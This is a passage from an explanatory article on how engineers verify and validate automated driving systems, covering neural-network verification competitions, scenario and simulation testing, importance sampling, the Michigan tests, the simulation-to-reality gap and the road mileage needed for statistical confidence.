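The ACAS Xu networks, which help aircraft avoid collisions and have 300 neurons each, show how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, a single property took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property. The 47 counterexamples are also useful to engineers because each identifies a specific situation in which a network breaks a stated property.

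A large network is not necessarily too hard to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. The traffic-sign networks have fewer than two million, yet no tool proved any of their properties. Counterexamples show that many of those properties were false, so better tools could not have proved them. The success rates also depend on which problems the organizers accept. The researchers who proposed some of the problem sets had already removed the properties that simple methods could prove.

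A proof about a single output also does not establish that a sequence of outputs is safe. An ACAS Xu property, for example, concerns one piece of advice in a given situation, not whether two aircraft will miss each other after following a series of such advice. To show that, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move. The competition includes 12 problems that combine a controller with a model of motion. Three tools solved all 12, but the models have only two to six variables.

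The tools themselves make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An early prototype accounted for 955 of these cases. The winner had one, on a set of problems in which researchers had hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Other sets are less likely to expose false proofs. On one set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two image classifiers, while the winner reported 123. The researchers who built that set had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples, so it gives little evidence on whether the extra 77 proofs are correct.

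Rounding also makes proofs harder to interpret. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control system, the winner recorded 34 proofs while two rivals each recorded 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. This probably happened because the organizers gave full marks to a counterexample whose output missed the required value by up to 0.0001, without penalizing tools that had proved the property. An assessor who relies on a proof should therefore ask what arithmetic it assumes and whether anyone has checked it independently. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of the properties they report as verified.

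### Why perception resists proof

The image properties in the competition mostly concern robustness. The tool takes one image and tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every image close to it. For a pedestrian detector, engineers want a much stronger proof that the network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Nobody can write down the set of inputs for this proof, because a formula that picked out exactly the images containing pedestrians would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

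Proofs about nearby images also cover very little of what a camera records. The indoor recognition problems include camera movements of up to a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves that far in half a millionth of a second. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network, which classifies small photographs, was right about 84% of the time, and the winning tool could prove its answer stable for 66% of the images. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large was right less than 58% of the time, with proofs for less than 36% of images.

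Some researchers avoid this difficulty by replacing the camera with a second neural network that generates images. In one problem about a taxiing aircraft, the generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The tools then had only four inputs to handle, and most of the tools settled all 60 properties. But the results apply only to images the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover a wet taxiway with glare if the generator never produces one.

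Engineers can only estimate a real detector's detection rate from a sample. The earlier requirement was to detect 9,999 out of 10,000 pedestrians. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 0.9999ⁿ probability of passing n independent tests without a miss. This probability falls below 5% at about 30,000 tests, so 30,000 detections in a row would support the requirement with 95% confidence. If the detector misses one pedestrian, engineers need about 47,400 tests in total for the same confidence.

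The tests must also be independent and representative. A thousand frames of one pedestrian are not independent, because whatever makes the system miss the person in one frame will probably make it miss them in the next. The overall detection rate can also be high even if the system performs poorly on a small group. If 1% of the pedestrians in the sample use wheelchairs, 30,000 tests include only about 300 wheelchair users. Detecting all 300 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate for that group is at least about 99%. The requirement therefore has to specify which pedestrians and conditions it covers, and that choice depends on the exposure model.

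### How complete is the coverage?

Supporters of formal methods can reasonably claim that proofs cover more scenarios than testing can. Zhao and colleagues write that formal methods can cover the entire scenario space "in a properly abstracted model". For example, the RSS proof for one car following another applies to every combination of speeds and gaps in the model, including ones that no tester would think to try. After a software change, developers may also need to make only a small update to a proof, whereas they might have to repeat many road tests.

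Zhao and colleagues largely accept the usual objection that this coverage extends only to the modelled world. They say coverage is complete only if engineers have translated every safety requirement correctly, the software obeys all of them, and its model matches the simulated environment perfectly. Even then, only the simulation would be completely covered, and it still differs from the road. They expect formal methods to fall short in practice because abstractions leave things out, real controllers have limited performance, and the calculations become too large.

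The model must also include an assumption about how other drivers behave. Zhao and colleagues note that if developers assume all the other drivers are trying to hit the car, it would have a collision every few seconds in dense traffic. Assuming that they all obey the rules probably underestimates the risk. Developers have to choose something in between, and a proof cannot show whether they chose well. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers also cannot model unknown scenarios.

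The reply is right about the limits of coverage but, as with Fetzer's objection, engineers can still use a proof to work out what to check by observation. For the RSS rule, they have to find out whether the car responds within 0.5 seconds, whether it brakes at 4 m/s², and how often the vehicles ahead brake harder than 8 m/s², all of which they can measure.

The results of separate proofs and tests still have to fit together. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian the system detects. The system has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and each step needs its own kind of specification. Engineers might prove that the decision is always right and show on a track that the brakes work. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the car can still hit that person, because the proof applies only to pedestrians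 the system has detected.

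## When do scenario tests and simulation count as validation?

Engineers can also test the whole system at once, so they don't have to combine separate proofs and tests. In a scenario test, they set up a traffic situation on a track or in a simulator, let the system drive, and record what happens. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that such tests capture interactions between perception, planning and control that tests of single components miss. A scenario test can support verification or validation, depending on how engineers chose the scenario and what they infer from the result.

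### One run, two claims

The same test run can support verification or validation, depending on how engineers chose the scenario. Suppose a car cuts in 12 m ahead of an automated car while driving 3 m/s slower, and the automated car brakes in time. If engineers chose this scenario because a requirement covers it, the run helps verify the system's behaviour there. If they drew it at random, along with 100,000 others, from the cut-ins that occur in the ODD, the run helps them estimate how often the system crashes during cut-ins, which is evidence for validation.

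Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Zhong and colleagues call functional, logical and concrete. "A car cuts in" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 m, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. As with requirement tests, a pass at one set of values applies to others only if the system behaves similarly there. Passing every cut-in test also doesn't show how often cut-ins happen or how the car handles other scenarios.

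Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, similarly distinguish between specific and general legal requirements. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, a manufacturer can present a table of pass-or-fail test results. For a general requirement, such as causing no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, the manufacturer also needs to argue which collisions fit that description.

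They estimate risk much as BMW's framework does, by adding up the risk from each scenario across the ODD. Continuous recordings of everyday driving can supply the exposure model because, unlike accident databases, they include cut-ins that ended harmlessly.

The sum also has to cover the whole ODD. Suppose the tested scenarios make up 99.9% of the situations a car meets, and the car crashes in one in a million of those tested scenarios. If it crashed in all the other situations, its overall crash rate would be about 1 in 1,000 situations. A long list of passed tests does not show that the car copes with nearly all of the remaining 0.1%, so an assessor needs another reason to believe that it does.

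### Three questions to ask of a simulator

Corso and colleagues describe three tasks that engineers can carry out on a black-box system in simulation. All three start from a stated property, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian".

| Task | What engineers look for | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any situation in which the system breaks the property | The system does not always meet the requirement |
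| Most-likely failure analysis | The failure with the highest probability in real use | This failure deserves attention first |
| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of all failures in real use | The risk is above or below an acceptable level |

For falsification, engineers usually turn the property into a score that measures how close the system came to breaking it. For collisions, the score might be the smallest distance between two cars during a run. An algorithm then varies the scenario to lower the score. If a cut-in at 12 m leaves 4 m between the cars and one at 9 m leaves 1 m, the algorithm tries a shorter gap next. It can find a crash in far fewer runs than random trials.

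A single crash refutes the claim that the system never crashes, at least in the simulator. The crash may matter little on the road, because an unrestricted search can find crashes that depend on other drivers behaving absurdly. Some engineers therefore penalize scenarios in which the other cars break traffic laws. The share of search runs that end in a crash is not a meaningful crash rate, because the search is designed to find crashes.

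If the search finds no failures, the evidence is weaker. Engineers can measure how evenly their runs fill the space of possible scenarios, for instance by finding the largest region that contains no run. But a small region of failures could still lie between the runs, and this measure doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs in practice.

Most-likely failure analysis uses an exposure model, so engineers can rank the failures they find by probability. But the probability of the most likely failure is not the total probability of failure. A system whose only failure has a probability of one in a million is safer than a system with 1,000 separate failures of one in ten million each. Each of the second system's failures is ten times less likely than the first system's, but together they add up to 1 in 10,000.

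Only the third task produces a number that an assessor can compare with an acceptance criterion. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that it can also accomplish the other two tasks, because engineers have to find failures and weigh their probabilities to do it. They applied their method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A simulator generated images for different approach angles and distances, and the method estimated how often the network would miss the runway.

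The company behind the aircraft was using this work to supplement its certification by the US aviation regulator. However, the estimate is for missed runways, not crashes, and like the proofs about the taxiing aircraft, it covers only the kinds of images the simulator generates.

### Correcting for an unnatural sample

A good system fails so rarely that engineers would need an impractical number of ordinary drives to measure its failure rate. Importance sampling reduces the number. Engineers make dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then correct the result for having done so. Corso and colleagues give the estimator, which in slightly simplified notation is:

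estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ / qᵢ) × Fᵢ

Here *N* is the number of runs, and Σ means the sum over all runs. For run *i*, *pᵢ* is the probability of its situation in real use, *qᵢ* is the probability of that situation in the simulator, and *Fᵢ* is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio *pᵢ / qᵢ* is the run's weight.

Suppose the probability of a harsh cut-in is 0.00001 in a real drive, but engineers raise it to 0.1 in simulation. Each simulated drive with a harsh cut-in then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. In 1,000 runs, 40 end in a crash, all of them in harsh cut-ins. The raw crash rate is 4%, but the weighted estimate is 40 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.000004, or 4 in a million. At the real cut-in rate, engineers would have needed about 10 million runs to see 40 crashes.

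Chance variation in the number of crashes gives a 95% range of roughly 2.8 to 5.2 in a million. An error in the exposure model can shift the estimate further. If harsh cut-ins actually occur in 1 drive in 10,000, ten times the modeled rate, the correct estimate is 40 in a million. More runs would not reveal this error, because they contain no information about how often people cut in on real roads.

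The calculation also depends on the roughly 900 drives without a harsh cut-in, each with a weight of about 1.1. One crash among them would have raised the estimate to about 1.1 in 1,000, nearly 300 times as high. And 900 crash-free drives show only that the crash rate in ordinary driving is below about 1 in 300, with 95% confidence. The figure of 4 in a million is therefore credible only if engineers have other evidence that the system almost never crashes in ordinary driving.

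The method works best when engineers oversample the situations in which the system being tested fails. In theory, they could eliminate chance variation by simulating only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Corso and colleagues point out that this would require already knowing the failure probability. Engineers therefore have to guess where the failures are, and they must give every situation that could cause a failure some chance of being simulated.

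### The Michigan competency test

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan released a first version of a two-part assessment in May 2025 and published the full method and results in October 2026. Its Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test, and its Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. Both are black-box tests, so an outside body could run them without the developer's code.

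The competency test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, Liu and colleagues used 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded driving to find out which gaps and speeds occur. They calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake in each situation and compared this with how hard people brake. They left out situations that were trivial or in which a collision was unavoidable, then sampled the rest, most densely among the hardest, to get 36 cases. They ran each case three times, and the car failed the skill if it collided even once.

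Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 driving system, passed the test on 6 of the 14 skills in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The table shows five of the skills.

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car that cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a person crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
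| Respond to an oncoming car that strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |

The two results for people crossing show that passing one scenario can be weak evidence of passing a similar one. The percentages are not crash rates for real driving, because the cases exclude easy situations and overrepresent hard ones. Liu and colleagues say that the competency test does not estimate a crash rate.

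A pass is assigned a confidence level of 95%, on the assumption that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The cut-in example sets the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is a strong assumption for software that can react very differently to two similar inputs. The 95% describes how much of the scenario the cases cover if the assumption holds.

The argument for coverage across scenarios is based on accident records. The 14 skills cover crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Accident records are a sensible basis for choosing scenarios, but these describe crashes by human drivers, and an automated system may crash in other ways.

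A system can also pass a scenario test despite near misses. Autoware never hit a car that drifted into its lane while travelling in the same direction, but Liu and colleagues rated its approach as aggressive in 51% of runs. They therefore report safety margins as well as collisions.

### The Michigan crash-rate test

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the system drives whole laps in continuous simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues model the other drivers on recorded driving, then add human error by giving each driver a small chance, at each moment, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these chances until the types of crash match real statistics.

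The test then applies importance sampling. At each step, the software estimates which nearby vehicle poses the greatest threat to the car under test and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other vehicles drive naturally. The software then weights each lap to correct for all the changed probabilities.

To check the traffic model, Liu and colleagues first ran the simulation with human drivers only. It produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to crash statistics. They also had no real data to check the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

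Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

The difference is so large that the exposure model could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If the simulated traffic made Autoware crash ten times too often, it would still crash about 100 times as often as people do. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that this version of Autoware was not ready for the road. A claim that another system crashes 20% less often than people would be much less certain, because a modest error in the exposure model could reverse it.

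The estimate also excludes crashes caused by missed objects, because Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users. The ODD was limited to US city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in dry weather. The result is a crash rate broken down by impact speed, so an assessor with a criterion for injuries would still have to work out how many people those crashes would hurt.

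The laps also exposed individual faults, so the same runs served for falsification. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another car edged in, and then froze. The fault occurred only when the two cars were in particular positions, and the developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on. Its manual already listed this limitation, so the scenario was unknown only to the testers.

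Importance sampling may be less useful for finding faults like these in a better system. The software judges which situations are dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the system under test, so it concentrates on situations that people find difficult. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Autoware failed often enough for 3,500 laps to reveal several odd faults, but a system that froze once in a million miles of calm traffic would probably complete the same laps without freezing.

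Liu and colleagues also tried both tests on a real track, mainly to show that they were feasible. A Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software faced a robotic dummy car in five cases and a dummy child in another five, and passed all ten. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Chosen scenarios or random driving?

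The two Michigan tests represent two approaches that engineers often treat as rivals. In scenario-based testing, they choose situations that they expect to be difficult. In mile-based testing, they let situations arise as they do in ordinary driving, on the road or in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, used simple models to compare how much each approach improves safety. (The lead author, Xingyu Zhao of the University of Warwick, is not the Zhao who wrote about formal certification methods.)

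One model assumes a car with a single fault, which engineers repair completely as soon as a test reveals it. If a random situation triggers the fault with probability *q*, the fault survives *t* random tests with probability (1 − *q*)ᵗ. The expected failure probability after testing is therefore *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. If engineers choose the tests instead, and each one triggers the fault with probability *d*, the result is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. Chosen tests are better only if *d* is greater than *q*, so the situations that engineers consider difficult must trigger this car's fault more often than random situations do.

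The comparison changes if the fault appears in only one type of scenario and engineers divide their tests equally among all types. Suppose there are 100 types and 10,000 tests, and the fault affects 1% of the situations within its type. The figures below follow from the Warwick formulas.

| | That type makes up 0.1% of driving | That type makes up 10% of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability before testing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
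| Tests of that type in random driving | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Tests of that type with equal shares | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that random driving misses the fault | 90% | 0.005% |
| Chance that equal shares miss the fault | 37% | 37% |

Giving each scenario type an equal share of the tests works better for the rare type, while random driving works far better for the common one. In this model, random driving becomes the better choice once a type makes up more than 1% of driving, which is its share of the tests. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always superior.

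The models are deliberately simple. Real cars have many faults, repairs can introduce new ones, and a test on a track costs more than a simulated mile. But the models still disprove the general claim that chosen scenarios make better use of a test budget. They also show why the number of faults found is a poor measure of progress. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues mention an IBM study of large software systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could repair many such faults without making the product noticeably safer.

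Engineers can run 100 tests for every scenario type and still estimate overall risk by weighting each type's failure rate by its share of real driving. This estimate is valid if the tests within each type are representative or suitably weighted. If engineers do not know how often each type occurs in real driving, the residual risk remains unknown even when the tests completely cover the listed types.

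### What makes a simulation credible?

A correct weighting is of little use if the simulated car behaves differently from the real one. Engineers need to check that the simulation software calculates what its designers intended, compare the model with physical tests, and state the conditions under which the comparison holds.

The first check is verification of the simulator. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop in exactly 25 m. A simple program that updates the car's position every tenth of a second, assuming its speed stays constant in between, would give a stopping distance of 26 m. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it would give 25.1 m. The extra metre in the first result comes entirely from the calculation, and engineers can find it without a real car.

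Engineers need a real car to find out whether a simulator's braking deceleration of 8 m/s² is right. They might brake it on a dry track at several speeds and with different loads, and compare the stopping distances with the simulated ones. If the comparison covers dry asphalt at up to 25 m/s, it does not support simulated tests on wet leaves or at 35 m/s. Someone has to record those limits, because the simulator will produce equally precise numbers outside them.

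According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on simulated rain, the gap between simulation and reality must be acceptable for the intended task. The paper describes direct checks, which compare simulated conditions with real data, and indirect checks, which compare how a system performs in simulated and real conditions. For rain, a direct check could compare the number of false lidar echoes from raindrops, and an indirect check could compare how many pedestrians a detector misses. Simulated rain that looks convincing to a person might fail both checks.

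Xingyu Zhao and colleagues propose an indirect check that compares failure rates. A simulator passes if its estimated rate differs from the real-world estimate by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated probability that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises it only to 91%. The simulator passes after engineers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9%.

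They then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. That narrow range applies to the simulated world, and the real rate could lie well outside it because the check allowed a difference of 2 percentage points from the road. The check also works only for fairly common events. 500 drives would probably include no crashes, and an inaccurate simulator might produce none either. Even when the simulated and real rates match, they can come from entirely different failures.

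A driving simulation combines models of sensors, tyres, roads and people, often from different suppliers, which makes its credibility harder to establish. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five frameworks for judging credibility and finds that all five assess models one at a time and rely largely on what each supplier reports about its own model. Individually accurate models can still produce a wrong result together, for example if one sends its data a tenth of a second late. Comparing the complete simulation with complete physical tests would reveal such errors, but according to the paper, the necessary data are often unavailable.

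### How large is the gap in practice?

Few experiments separate the causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did so in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of both. They ran matching lane-keeping and obstacle-avoidance tests in four ways:

- The car, the track and the sensor data were all simulated.
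- The real car moved, but its driving software received simulated sensor data.
- The real car moved and used its real sensors, with simulated obstacles added to the data.
- Everything was real.

The full simulation underestimated how much the real car's behaviour varied, because its model of the car's motion was too idealised. Using the real car made the motion realistic but didn't remove the errors in the software's sensor input. The version with real sensor data and added obstacles came closest to reality. Of the partly simulated versions, only this one reproduced the real system's failures. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and acceleration did.

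This test used a model car in two rooms, so the gap may differ in size for a full-size car in traffic. The finding about perception is still relevant to the Michigan work, because Liu and colleagues again gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles when they ran it in a real car among virtual traffic. The crashes on the track were consistent with those in the simulation, but this comparison tested the car's motion, not its perception.

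In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 94% report some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies use more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that simulated images look more realistic does not establish whether a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road.

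According to the review, the gap can mislead engineers in two ways. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen in reality, while false confidence arises when the simulator misses a real failure. Engineers can check for false alarms by repeating the simulated failures on a track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took this approach, using simulation to select track tests for a real automated car.

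False confidence is harder to detect, because the evidence for it lies among thousands or millions of simulated passes. Engineers who repeat only the failures will never find it, so they also need to repeat a sample of the passes, including some close to the limits of the simulator's validity. An imperfect simulator can still be useful for finding failures, because engineers can check each one, but an estimate of a low crash rate depends on all the runs in which nothing happened, and they can check only a few of those.

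## How much road driving would validate a system before release?

Engineers can avoid a simulator's errors by driving the car on real roads. They count the crashes or injuries in the ODD and compare the rate with the acceptance criterion. This works for frequent events, but deaths are so rare that the required distance can reach hundreds of millions of miles.

### The distance without an event

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. Divide a drive of *d* miles into *n* short stretches, so that the probability of a crash in each is λ*d*/*n*. The probability of getting through all of them is (1 − λ*d*/*n*)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches the value given by the Poisson distribution:

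probability of no crash in *d* miles = e^(−λ*d*)

To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below λ, testers choose a distance that a car with a rate of exactly λ would complete without a crash only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λ*d*) to 0.05 gives *d* = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. The test therefore has to be about three times as long as the average distance between crashes at rate λ.

The 95% confidence level means that an unacceptable car would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that has passed is acceptable, which also depends on what was known about the car beforehand.

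In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to US roads. Traffic crashes there killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

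If the testers allow one death, the probability that a car at the limit passes is e^(−λ*d*)(1 + λ*d*). This is 5% when λ*d* is about 4.74, so the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The testers have to choose this allowance before they start, because if they plan for no deaths but extend the test to 435 million miles after one occurs, a car at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

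A car with half the human death rate would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death, because its chance of passing is only 22%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles more informative tests would require, all at 95% confidence.

| What testers want to do | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
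| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than this is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so much driving because an estimate with that precision needs about 96 events. The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that many crashes go unreported. One correction for underreporting doubles the human crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles, which halves the crash-free distance in the first row.

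### The earlier argument about aircraft software

Butler and Finelli made the same argument about software in general more than twenty years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

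Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from how a program improves as they fix its bugs. In one of the six programs they examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. If this trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

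Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot confirm ultra-high dependability in software-based systems, a conclusion that *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

The problem is less extreme for cars. At 25 mph, the US death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 2,000 times the failure rate in Butler and Finelli's flight example, so testing would take a decade with 100 vehicles rather than a million years.

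### From false braking to a test distance

ISO 21448 includes an example of how to derive a test distance for automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a human driver when a collision seems imminent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the derivation from the standard's clauses and appendices.

The hazardous behaviour is braking when there is nothing to brake for. The car behind may then hit the braking car. Drivers cannot always prevent the collision, which can injure people, so the developers need an acceptance criterion.

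The example requires that false braking happen no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this requirement as a positive risk balance, since the system exists to prevent rear-end collisions and should not cause more than it could prevent.

Developers calculate the benchmark by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. A factor below one adjusts for collisions in which the human driver in front had a good reason to brake. Developers then apply a safety factor, as in BMW's framework. Betschinske and colleagues give no values for these quantities, so the figures below are invented.

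| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance driven in a year | 600 billion km |
| Rear-end collisions in a year | 120,000 |
| Average distance between collisions | 5 million km |
| After excluding the half that followed justified braking | 10 million km |
| Acceptance criterion, with a safety factor of 2 | At most one false braking in 20 million km |
| Validation target at 67% confidence | 22 million km without false braking |
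| Validation target at 95% confidence | 60 million km |
| Validation target at 99% confidence | 92 million km |

The validation targets use the same Poisson formula as before. ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence in its example and sets no minimum. At 67%, a system exactly at the limit has a one in three chance of passing. Raising the confidence to 99% multiplies the required distance by about 4.2 (Betschinske and colleagues say 4.6, but their formula gives 4.2).

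Counting every false braking as a collision makes the test too strict, because often nobody is close behind. But the comparison also assumes that the system prevents every human rear-end collision, which makes the test too lenient. If the system prevented only half of those collisions, a positive risk balance would require half the rate of false braking, and the test distance would double.

The Poisson model also assumes that false braking events happen independently and at a constant average rate. A metal bridge that causes false radar detections would break this assumption, because a test car that crosses it daily might brake there every time, while a car on another route would never encounter it. Developers therefore have to justify their choice of routes.

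The car fails the test if it brakes falsely even once before reaching the target. The developers may then have to modify the system and start a new test, depending on how severe the event could have been.

For automated driving, the same derivation gives distances too long for anyone to drive before release. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft ISO document suggesting that level 3 systems need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems, which a human supervises throughout. That much testing cannot by itself support an equally strong claim about a system that drives without supervision, though it may be a reasonable amount.

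The acceptance criterion can change the required distance even more than the confidence level does. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) describes a principle from railway safety that limits the risk from any one technical system to a twentieth of the natural death rate at around age ten, when that rate is lowest. The limit is about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. For someone who travels 10,000 km a year in automated cars, it allows one death in 4 billion km. Demonstrating that rate would take about 12 billion km of driving without a death, about 27 times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

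### Ways to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the required driving distance. They rated each method on whether engineers can calculate the saving, how much it threatens the result's validity, whether engineers still lack anything they need to use it, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. The table shows ratings as positive (+), neutral (0) or negative (−), and gives a range where the rating depends on how engineers apply the method.

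| Approach | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Readiness | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour | + | 0 to + | + | + |
| Split hazardous behaviour into a trigger and a response | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Rely on independent redundant channels | + | 0 | + | − |
| Accept less confidence or a smaller safety factor | + | − | + | + |
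| Test sequentially | + | 0 | + | + |
| Use Bayesian statistics | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| Drive on more demanding routes | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extrapolate from near misses | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Replay recorded drives | + | 0 | − | − |
| Use scenario tests | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they don't claim to be objective. A subsidiary of the car supplier Continental funded the work and employs some of the researchers.

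Developers can reduce the driving required by setting a limit on false brakings instead of on the collisions they cause. Suppose that another car is close behind in one in ten false brakings, and that its driver fails to stop in one in five of those cases. Then only one false braking in 50 causes a collision, so developers can allow 50 times as many false brakings as collisions, and the 60 million km in the example falls to 1.2 million. But if drivers fail to stop twice as often as assumed, the new limit allows twice as many collisions as intended. Developers therefore need evidence for both probabilities. A system that drives continuously can also change these probabilities, for example through the distance it keeps from the car ahead.

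Sequential testing lets testers check results as they accumulate, using rules designed for this. Its main advantage is that one event need not force them to start again. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a common sequential test can pass a system in less than the ordinary event-free distance only if testers accept a risk of more than about 92% that they will reject a system that is good enough.

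In **Bayesian statistics**, the assessor starts with a "prior", a statement of how plausible each possible rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same 3/λ as before. Jeffreys' prior, a widely used alternative, gives about 1.9/λ, which would reduce 275 million miles to 176 million. The reduction comes entirely from giving low rates more weight from the start. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

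Engineers can estimate how often a car would collide by recording how close it comes to collisions, fitting a statistical curve to the closest approaches, and extending the curve to the point of contact. Studies that did this with ordinary driving data got collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than counting collisions would require. However, the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme versions of near misses, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them without a series of near misses beforehand.

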